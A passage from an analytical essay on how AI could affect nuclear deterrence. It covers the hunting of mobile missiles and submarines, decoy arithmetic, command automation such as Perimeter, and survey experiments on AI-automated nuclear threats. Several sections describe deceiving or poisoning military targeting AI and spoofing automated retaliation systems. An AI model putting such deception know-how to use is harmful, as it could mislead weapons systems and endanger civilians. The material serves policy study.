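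Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes drones that can circle outside enemy airspace for long periods, robotic vehicles that operate near enemy waters, and ground sensors that identify a vehicle by its sound and vibration. Press argues that no single device has to find every launcher, because AI can sort the combined data and pick out faint patterns. Press also objects that sceptics assess each new sensor by itself and declare it inadequate, when real hunters use many at once.

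A country trying to find another's nuclear forces can also learn a great deal about them in advance. During the Cold War, American forces studied the patrol areas, preferred routes and communication habits of Soviet submarines in peacetime. They placed sensors at points the submarines had to pass and practised following the submarines. Press expects a similar approach to missiles on land. Someone who knows a Russian missile brigade's habits can search the places it tends to use rather than the whole country.

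Even some sceptics accept part of this view. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more data on mobile launchers than its analysts can process. He thought AI could plausibly shrink the area to search, and therefore to bomb, by orders of magnitude.

Governments have long wanted this capability. The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project of the late 1980s that tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The AI of that period struggled with such tasks. More recently, DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles* described growing American spending on a secret effort to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Paul Bracken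 wrote in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing investment in finding mobile missiles.

Pimpale's 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which imagines the mid-2030s, presents the boldest recent version of this view. Pimpale argues that huge radar constellations and orbiting missile interceptors rely on known technology but are too expensive or slow to build today. If AI did most of the design and engineering, a state with a large enough lead in AI might field them in two to five years, before its rival could adapt. Pimpale assesses only whether a counterforce strike is technically possible, not whether a government would order one.

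Pimpale also thinks a disarming attack is easiest in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons sit at known bases. A crisis makes the attack harder, because the defender sends launchers and submarines out to hide. If that is right, mobile forces are most vulnerable in the first hours of a crisis, before they leave their bases.

### Why fear of exposure may be enough

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers in 2017. Like Acton, they think perceived vulnerability is enough to make a crisis dangerous. They add that a nearly effective tracking system could be worse than an effective one, since it would leave both sides unsure of what an attack would achieve. The workshop participants disagreed about how real the threat was. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track retaliatory forces, while a group that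 included a leading expert on computer-generated fakes thought the side hiding its forces could always fool it.

One response open to a government that fears for its hidden forces is launch on warning. At the start of this century, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It has since invested in a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, whose silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without active defences. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders stopped trusting their mobile missiles to survive and now plan to fire during an American attack instead of after it. They infer this partly from debates in the Russian military press, so Russia's motive is less certain than the investment itself.

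Pre-delegation has precedents too. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system that would have passed launch authority to field commanders if it could no longer reach the leadership. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Both prepare for retaliation after a catastrophe. Authority to fire at the first sign of being tracked would be much riskier, and a state that expected to lose its submarines one by one might be tempted to grant it.

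Dispersing mobile launchers early can create pressure to strike, even though no missiles are fired. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, according to Pimpale, so sending them out makes them far harder to find. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that satellites unable to track a launcher continuously could still detect crews preparing to leave. An attacker that sees these preparations and believes war is coming has a reason to strike before the launchers disperse. The defender can foresee this, so it has a reason to send them out sooner, perhaps while diplomats are still talking.

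The most extreme response is early use. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, reports that some observers think smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively" before they lose their forces. But Ellsberg's threshold stays high against a superpower that is certain to retaliate, even when the launchers are exposed. Acton's suggestion that a frightened state would fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into stopping is more plausible.

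### How many launchers would survive

A disarming attack has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a probability q of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average 100(1 − q) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is q¹⁰⁰. At q = 0.95, five launchers survive on average, and the attacker has about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all.

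| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The last column shows why small nuclear powers have more to fear from better search. An attacker with a 0.95 chance of destroying each launcher would almost certainly fail to disarm a state with 100 of them, but would probably succeed against a state with ten. A state worried about AI tracking might therefore build more launchers, even though that contributes to an arms race.

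The independence assumption is important and probably wrong. All the launchers in a force use similar vehicles, radios and camouflage, and the attacker relies on the same satellites and software to find them. Software that can recognize one launcher under a net can therefore probably recognize the others, while software that can't may miss dozens at once.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tracking system works as designed, which gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. There is a 10% chance that the defender has found a way around the system, which lowers the attacker's chance to 59%. The average is still 95%, so five of the 100 launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 33%, and there is a 10% chance that about 41 survive.

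An attack at those odds would carry a two-in-three chance of nuclear retaliation, which should deter almost anyone, but also a one-in-three chance of destroying every launcher. A search system can therefore be much too unreliable to justify an attack and still frighten the state it is aimed at. That state would have less reason for alarm if it knew that the attacker also judged the odds too poor, but it cannot be sure.

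Strikes may not succeed or fail independently, because their timing can help the defender. Unless every weapon arrives at nearly the same moment, the first explosions warn the remaining crews, who can move or fire.

Missile defence, by contrast, helps the attacker, but how much it helps depends on how many missiles survive the attack. Pimpale assumes the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Against five surviving missiles with one warhead each and no decoys, the defence could fire eight interceptors at each missile. It would then have about a 99% chance of stopping all five, if the interceptors succeed or fail independently. Against 41 missiles it could fire only about one interceptor at each, and roughly 18 would get through. The assumption of independence is also doubtful here, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

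An attacker would not know any of these probabilities in advance. It can practise following one submarine or one brigade, but it can't rehearse an attack on an entire nuclear force. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe it if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

### Finding and hitting mobile missiles

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect an object, recognize it as a launcher, follow it until a weapon arrives, and then hit it. If each of these four steps works 98% of the time, the whole attack works about 92% of the time, so about eight launchers out of 100 survive.

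Detection is improving fast, but ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once in less than 1% of the hours. They conclude that even continuous camera coverage shouldn't pose a significant threat to nuclear forces.

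Radar works at night and through cloud. Some radars form images of the ground, and others detect moving vehicles by how their motion shifts the echo's frequency. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites designed to track mobile launchers. Building and running it for 20 years would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion, and it could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

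Radar satellites have become much cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that cost $5–10 million each and can show details as small as 25 centimetres. But each one surveys only about a hundredth of the area that a satellite in the 2007 study would have covered. By this rough measure, a dollar buys perhaps one to three times as much radar coverage as it did with the older design. The greater benefit is that many small satellites pass overhead more often and are harder to shoot down. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently, which a rich state could now afford.

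Tracking a particular launcher is harder than photographing it. A sample research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation argues that many writers underrate the gaps between satellite passes. In a 20-minute gap, a launcher travelling at 60 km/h could move 20 km unseen, and software would then have to distinguish it from all the other heavy vehicles in the area. AI would be most useful at this step, but the defender would be trying to fool it and may use methods never shown in peacetime exercises.

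MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that most scholars overestimate an attacker's ability to find mobile missiles because they assume the launcher crews will operate badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate keep the missiles survivable for now, and technical countermeasures could extend that into the near future. The Chinese arms-control scholar Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that an American space radar could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently. He still did not consider them safe, because the American arsenal is so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for some uncertainty about a launcher's location by bombing a wider area.

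An attacker would need many warheads to target mobile launchers, even if it knew every launcher's position when it fired. Geist and Lohn report a RAND model in which the launcher keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, the attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. Covering 100 launchers would therefore take 300 of the larger warheads or 500 of the smaller ones.

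Nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and at flight times of a few minutes even conventional weapons might be enough. Geist and Lohn worry most about this possibility. The attacker would have to move its forces close to the launchers and might have only minutes to use them, so it would be under pressure to strike as soon as it had the chance. The defender would notice the forces gathering around its borders and might conclude that it had to fire first. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that drones could also help to follow launchers, but getting them close is also difficult, because they can't fly over an opponent's territory in peacetime and have to get past its air defences in wartime.

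In the best-known wartime hunt for mobile missiles, during the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's Scuds even though it controlled the sky. Each launch helped the searchers by revealing the crew's position, but that clue would come too late for anyone trying to stop a nuclear launch. Stanley (2006), writing for the US Air Force's university, judged the threat from mobile ballistic missiles to be at least as great as it had been at the height of the Cold War.

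Lieber and Press reply that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. That is a fair reason not to use 1991 to predict how future searches would go. Kemp, in *Countering Mobile Missiles*, describes mobile missiles as whole systems with their own command and logistics, so a convoy of support vehicles could also give away a well-hidden missile. American planners have begun to worry about their own launchers as well. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of American mobile launchers against Chinese forces as an open question. Those launchers would probably operate on islands and coasts, where they would have much less room to hide than launchers in the Russian interior.

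Public evidence suggests that a large, competently run force that has already dispersed would probably survive an attack, while a small force with few roads to move on looks much less secure. Press warns that outsiders can't measure the balance precisely because a few Pentagon offices have the best information, and he suspects that even the Russians and Chinese are unsure how safe their own forces are. This uncertainty weakens the case for alarm and the sceptics' reassurance equally.

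### Weapons at known bases

In June 2025 Ukraine showed how exposed a force can be when its location is known. It smuggled small armed drones deep into Russia, launched them near several airfields and hit bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. The aircraft were parked in the open at bases that anyone could find on commercial satellite images, so the difficulty was getting the drones close enough rather than finding the targets.

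The attack therefore shows that cheap conventional weapons can destroy part of a nuclear force, and that distance from the front no longer protects it. It provides no evidence that anyone can track a launcher in a forest or a submarine at sea. It also wasn't an attempt to disarm Russia, which still had its land-based missiles and submarines.

The attack is more relevant to launchers still in their garrisons, because those are at known locations too. A state that had watched the attack would have good reason to build shelters, guard the surrounding roads and keep some launchers permanently in the field. It might also send them all out at the first sign of trouble, with the risks already described.

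### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, largely because of physics that better software can't change. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so hunters depend mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Designers have made submarines extremely quiet, while commercial shipping adds to the background noise. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

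AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues, such as sonar recordings, radar images of the sea surface, and readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a steel hull. Horowitz mentions an American navy programme, Task Force Ocean, that tried to build ocean datasets and train software to track targets better than people can. But combining data only helps if the sensors have picked up something. Fetter and Sankaran find that a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

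Another obstacle is the number of sensors needed. A submarine can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Monitoring 10 million square miles, or about 26 million square kilometres, would take at least 330,000 sensors if each could detect a quiet submarine 5 km away, and more than 8 million if the range were only 1 km. These ranges are invented for illustration. AI software that doubled the 5 km range by filtering out noise would cut the number of sensors by a factor of four, from 330,000 to about 83,000.

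Each sensor also needs power and a way to report what it detects. Uncrewed underwater vehicles mostly have low endurance, and they can communicate covertly only over short distances. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a sensor in the deep ocean has to use sound, trail a cable or come to the surface. A delayed report loses value quickly, because after an hour a submarine travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres. Complete coverage would also require placing sensors in waters where the other side can remove them or feed them false signals.

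Chokepoints make submarines much easier to find, and Cold War history supports the pessimists on this point. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open Atlantic. Press writes that in some periods the United States tracked and trailed all of them. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at this than people commonly acknowledge, but he does not think it ever made a disarming first strike possible. Both claims can be true, because the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land.

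Geography still favours some countries' submarines over others. American submarines sail directly into the open Atlantic and Pacific. Russian and Chinese ones generally stay closer to home, where their own navies can protect them but a hunter has less water to search. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press offered no valid technical basis for including American submarines among the forces at risk. Winter-Levy also cites a study by the naval analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

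An attacker would also need to find all of a country's submarines. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escaped could devastate the attacker's country. But submarine fleets are small and share the same design, so if one submarine is lost, the others are especially likely to be lost too. Press describes submarines as "fail-deadly" because a technical breakthrough could turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most vulnerable, and its owner might see no sign of the change.

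As with a poisoned targeting model, the owner comes under pressure to act only if it learns of the breakthrough during a crisis, or wrongly suspects one. A submarine that missed a scheduled message because of a broken radio would, for some hours, look the same as one that an enemy had sunk. A government with only two or three submarines at sea might act before finding out which had happened.

### Conventional attacks that look like a counterforce strike

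Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, radars and communication networks, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. An attack on a shared system can cause inadvertent escalation. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) defines this as one side acting deliberately without realizing that the other will see the act as escalation.

Satellites are the clearest example. Fetter and Sankaran report that Russian and Chinese analysts have described plans to weaken American precision weapons and missile defences, cut communications with forces overseas, and stop the United States from tracking mobile targets. Each aim makes sense in a conventional war, but some American communication satellites carry both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders. If several failed at about the same time, American leaders would have to decide whether China was trying to win a naval battle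 or to prevent the president from ordering retaliation.

AI-assisted search adds a reason to attack such systems. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshop suggested defeating an AI tracking system by attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI itself. Lalwani mentions that a defender could use anti-satellite weapons to create gaps in coverage for its launchers to move through. The defender would mean this as self-protection, but blinding the opponent also looks like preparation for a first strike, especially if the same network carries missile warnings.

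Tools and operations meant for conventional war can also threaten nuclear forces. States are building large satellite constellations mainly for conventional war, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that these could make rivals fear for their nuclear forces. A drone searching for conventional missile launchers will also detect nuclear ones, and some launchers may be hard to tell apart. Pimpale notes that attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, may now carry nuclear weapons too. A navy that sinks them in a conventional war could unintentionally reduce its opponent's nuclear force.

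Misreading an intrusion, as Hoffman describes, would be especially dangerous in a nuclear command network. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker would probably need access to such a network long before disabling it, and a hacker looking for conventional war plans might enter part of it without knowing its nuclear role.

Large satellite constellations could reduce some of this danger. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 small satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on Earth. An enemy could destroy many satellites without cutting off communications, and the owner could launch replacements. Losing a few would be much less frightening than losing one of the handful of large satellites on which nuclear communications have traditionally depended. This would help only if the military moves its warning and communications onto such networks, and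 it would not protect launchers that the same technology might expose.

### Attacking before a rival's AI matures

If a state believed that a rival's AI would eventually be able to find and destroy its nuclear forces, it might consider a preventive attack on the AI project itself. In Ellsberg's terms, the expected loss of its deterrent could push P below F. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this threat into a form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. States would expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to giving one country dominance, first covertly and if necessary by attacking data centres, so no state would gain much from racing ahead. One objection is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas states have not agreed on what would make an AI project intolerable, so a nervous state might strike too early or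 too late. Sabotage may also only delay a project whose methods and trained models exist in several places, and the threat of it gives the leader a reason to hide its progress and hurry. The most serious objection is that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war the policy is supposed to prevent. Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to go from gaining a sufficient lead to fielding the weapons. If that is even roughly right, a threatened state would have time to build more launchers or negotiate before it had to consider such an attack.

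## The view that AI, even fallible AI, can steady deterrence

AI can help one side search for nuclear forces, but it can also help the other side hide them. Some scholars think that better hiding, faster warning and more dependable retaliation could make a crisis calmer than it would be without AI. They seem to be in a minority. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University used a chatbot to search for recent writing on the two subjects. He found that the several hundred results, leaving aside the US military's own views, were mostly negative. This is a rough measure of opinion, and it doesn't settle who is right.

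### Fooling the searcher

The idea of mutual assured AI malfunction assumes that a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack possible. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with the work of Edward Geist, co-author of the RAND study on AI and nuclear war, who thinks AI may help more with deception than with search. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) gives an early version of this argument, and Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives the full version.

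Geist's main idea is the "fog-of-war machine". Karadeniz (2025), in a review that shares the book's title, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the machine as a deception system that combines AI-generated fakes, false signals and ways of fooling radar. A state that owned one would try to fill its opponent's sensors with false targets while its real launchers moved unnoticed.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), another review of the book, gives Geist's two reasons for thinking that better sensors are not enough. One is that the data may be false. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher at a crossroads, while an intercepted radio message places the same unit 50 km away. To decide which source to believe, an analyst needs some theory of how the enemy deceives. He can't get that theory from the data alone, because the enemy may have tampered with any of it. More photographs of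 the crossroads won't help if the object there is a good decoy.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a satellite sees 20 similar trucks on one pass and 20 on the next. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the first set to the second. Efficient methods can find the best match without trying them all, but once software has to match three or more passes together, no known method is fast in every case. Extra data can rule out some false interpretations of the battlefield, but it also adds to the work. An attacker needs the answer before the launchers move far from where the sensors saw them.

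Lin admires the book but points out that this second reason applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough, so the complexity argument can't show that a search will fail. But it suggests that a defender should make the attacker's problem as hard as possible, for example by having many identical vehicles cross paths under trees.

#### A calculation with decoys

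In a hypothetical case, a defending state has 100 launchers and 1,000 decoys. The attacker's classifier, the model that sorts launchers from everything else, correctly flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the decoys. The attacker therefore has 145 aim points, of which 95 are launchers and 50 are decoys. If the defender learns to deceive the classifier into flagging 50% of the decoys, the number of decoys among the aim points rises to 500 and the total to 595.

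An attacker with 300 warheads could send two to each of the 145 aim points, but could cover only about half of the 595. With 595 aim points, the attack would destroy about 48 launchers and leave 52, even if every warhead destroyed its target. The attacker would do worse if the targets kept moving while the warheads were in flight. At the RAND model's figure of three large warheads per aim point, the attacker would need 435 warheads for 145 aim points and 1,785 for 595. Before it expired, the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

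Decoys use up the attacker's warheads but don't hide launchers. The classifier misses the same five launchers in both cases, so an attacker with enough warheads would do equally well against 145 or 595 aim points. If camouflage cut the share of launchers detected from 95% to 70%, however, 30 launchers would survive an attack on every aim point, no matter how many warheads the attacker had.

The attacker could also check each object with more sensors. Suppose it uses five, each of which recognizes 95% of launchers but mistakes 50% of decoys for launchers, and it strikes only objects that all five identify as launchers. If the sensors' errors are independent, about 77 launchers and 31 decoys pass. This leaves the attacker with only about 109 aim points, but it misses 23 launchers. A better way of combining the readings would miss fewer. The defender's best reply is a decoy that looks like a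 launcher to cameras, radar and heat sensors alike, because the sensors then make the same mistakes and the extra checks remove few decoys.

China's armed forces are training to deceive enemy AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data into an enemy's systems. They also practise spotting errors by their own machines. The training shows that China takes this kind of deception seriously, but whether the tricks would work in war depends on how easily the enemy's models fail.

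#### If the attacker doesn't know

Deception can protect retaliation without deterring an attack. An attacker who knows that its enemy has about 100 launchers, and then receives 595 aim points, can tell that something is wrong. It is more dangerous if the classifier confidently reports exactly 100 launchers, 60 of which are decoys. The attacker then believes it can destroy the whole force, strikes, and finds itself in a nuclear war with an enemy that still has 60 launchers. In Ellsberg's terms, it greatly overestimated F, the value of striking first.

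McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) worry about this kind of mistake more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department. Outsiders can't easily judge how well a military's AI performs, so leaders may wrongly believe that their own AI gives them an advantage and use nuclear weapons as a result.

The most direct reply is Horowitz's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that so many things could go wrong in an attack on mobile launchers, especially when their owner is trying to hide them, that an attacker is likely to hesitate. On this view, an attacker only has to suspect deception, even without detecting a particular instance. The defender can encourage that suspicion by publicizing its use of decoys and data tampering, while keeping the methods secret. This would probably work better on a cautious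 government than on one that has just spent heavily on a search system and wants to believe it works.

Lin adds that the defender knows its own vehicles best and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess. States responded to missile defences by putting several warheads and decoys on each missile, and bomber crews responded to radar by flying low and jamming it. These examples support Geist on whether forces survive, but they are less reassuring about crises. Multiple warheads let one missile threaten several silos, which increased the advantage of striking first. Countermeasures also take time to build, so a state could be exposed until it caught up.

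Deception can also harm people outside the conflict. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) considers how far a deceiver is responsible when an attacker strikes a false location where there are civilians. With nuclear weapons the harm would be enormous, since a warhead is just as destructive when it is aimed at a decoy instead of a launcher.

### More time and sturdier command

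Other optimists hope that AI will work well enough to give leaders more time for nuclear decisions. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that a long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Once leaders give an order, crews need 5 to 15 minutes to carry it out. If officers take five minutes to assess the warning and crews need 15 to launch, leaders have ten minutes to decide. If software cut the launch procedure to five minutes, they would have 20. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave much less time.

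AI might also help days before any launch, by spotting unusual traffic around warhead stores or troops gathering where they normally don't. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, senior officials learned of Soviet forces on the island at least 36 hours after an American aircraft had photographed them. A government that learns of preparations sooner has more time to ask about them, protect its forces or negotiate.

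AI could also help keep command networks working. McDonnell and colleagues describe software that finds flaws, installs fixes and detects unusual behaviour on a network. If an attack or a fault disabled some satellites, the software could look for commercial or allied replacements. Leaders who expect to remain able to send orders have less reason to strike early. In Ellsberg's formula, this makes S less bad and raises the threshold for striking first.

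The same study also suggests software that warns a government when a routine exercise might cross a rival's red line, or that favours options for calming a conflict. It cites the Cuban missile crisis, when few of President Kennedy's advisers argued against military action. This seems the weakest of the proposals, because advisers would soon learn that the software always favoured restraint and might start ignoring it.

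Support for using AI in warning is fairly broad. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) predicts that AI will benefit both early warning and second-strike forces if governments introduce it properly. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former American arms-control official, says that AI has to run throughout nuclear command systems but that the president must keep the decision to launch.

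#### Platforms without crews

Horowitz suggests that uncrewed bombers could stay in the air for weeks or months with refuelling, and uncrewed submarines could stay at sea for years. This would help small nuclear powers most, because they have few bombers and submarines, and each has to keep returning to base. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, though outsiders disagree about how far along it is. The United States considered whether its B-21 bomber should fly without a crew, but General Robin Rand, who was in charge of its bombers, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board.

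Horowitz's reason was the risk of losing control. A submarine crew can question a garbled message or notice that an order makes no sense, but an uncrewed submarine that has lost contact can only follow its instructions. If those instructions forbid it to fire without a new order, an enemy can neutralize it by cutting communications. If they allow it to fire without one, a broken antenna could set off an attack by mistake. Horowitz thinks most countries won't build such systems if they expect to lose control over them, though he admits that Russia is a large exception.

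#### Whether the extra minutes last

The main objection to this view is that rivals will speed up too. McDonnell and colleagues describe a downward spiral in which each country adopts AI to decide and act faster, leaving all of them with less time. Warning software meant to reassure leaders can also alarm them. If it mistook a technical fault in communications, such as a broken cable, for an attack, leaders might escalate.

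The optimists can answer that the tools differ in how they affect the time each side has to decide. Earlier detection gives one side more time without taking any from the other, whereas faster missiles and quicker strike planning leave the other side with less. Speeding up launch orders falls in between, because it gives leaders longer to think but also makes launch on warning more practical and leaves less time to stop an order sent by mistake.

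There may be simpler ways to gain time. An article in War on the Rocks describes an American warning officer who has less than two minutes to assess and report an alarm, and discusses whether a president could issue a delayed launch order. A president who could do so would have less reason to fear losing control of the retaliation, and would not have to launch before knowing whether the alarm was real.

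### Letting a machine guarantee retaliation

The Soviet Union went further with Perimetr (usually called Perimeter or Dead Hand in English), the precedent for pre-delegation mentioned earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates its entry into service to 1985. The system followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), once someone had switched Perimeter on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked its link to the leadership and, if the link was dead, passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. That official might have been a minister or, according to Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine Still Activated*, a 25-year-old fresh from military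 academy.

Accounts of Perimeter differ. Horowitz writes elsewhere that, in most accounts, the system would have given authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order, but that experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the system "alleged". Much of the popular coverage draws on one journalist, Thompson (2009), who relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Yarynich helped to build Perimeter, so he was well placed to know, but articles that repeat his account don't independently confirm it. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that the system still existed but, as far as he knew, was not on hair-trigger alert.

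#### Why it might have calmed the Soviet leadership

At the end of 1983 the United States placed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit. A faulty radar or a flock of geese could have forced a decision in that time. Thompson explains that Perimeter allowed leaders who received an ambiguous alarm to switch the system on and wait. It would do nothing if the alarm was false, but would retaliate against a real attack even if the leaders were dead. An explosion on one's own soil is also much easier to confirm than a launch thousands of kilometres away.

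Ellsberg's formula shows the effect. The earlier values of 0 for peace, −60 for striking first and −100 for being struck first give a threshold of 0.6. If 30 points of the −100 reflect the leaders' horror of dying without hitting back, and Perimeter removes that fear, the value of being struck first becomes −70 and the threshold rises to 60/70, or about 0.86. It would then take a much more alarming signal to make launching look like the better choice.

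The Soviet Union kept the system secret from the United States, so it did little to deter an American attack. It was valuable because it restrained the Soviet side. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American version that would deter attacks, partly because faster and stealthier missiles leave less time to respond.

#### Automated threats as a weapon

Schwartz and Horowitz examine a different use of AI, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may be more convincing, since fear of death wouldn't stop the computer from launching. A state could use such a threat to protect a conquest.

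They tested the idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. He keeps the final decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning network detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's orders.

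The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 British adults to versions of the scenario. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 adults and dropped a sentence that might have exaggerated the contrast by saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The third, in October 2024, showed 117 members of the British Parliament both versions in random order.

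| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

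In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin, depending on the version. The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

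Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) simplify the results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* when they write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Only the first study found both effects. The politicians saw the two versions side by side, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The scenario also removed a doubt that real leaders would have about whether the machine is really switched on. The experiments give some reason to fear that a leader might find automation tempting, but they don't show that such a threat would succeed.

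The system in the experiment is also much more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, then passed the decision to a person. In the experiment, Putin's system would launch by itself on a warning of conventional weapons. It would give its owner no extra time to think, and NATO would have to worry about how a machine might interpret every flight.

#### Accidents and deception

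Even Perimeter's more cautious design could fail. Suppose its sensors wrongly report an explosion on one day in 1,000, and it loses contact with the leadership on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But a single event, such as a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow, could set off the sensors and kill the leadership with no American missile involved. The person in the bunker would then have to work out what had happened, perhaps without anyone to consult.

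Modern AI could make such a system harder to predict than one with fixed rules. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn about hackers. A third country might fake the signs of an attack to start a war between its enemies. An attacker might instead fake a signal that the leadership was still alive, to prevent retaliation. If the system's owner discovered this weakness during a crisis, it would lose the reassurance that had allowed it to wait.

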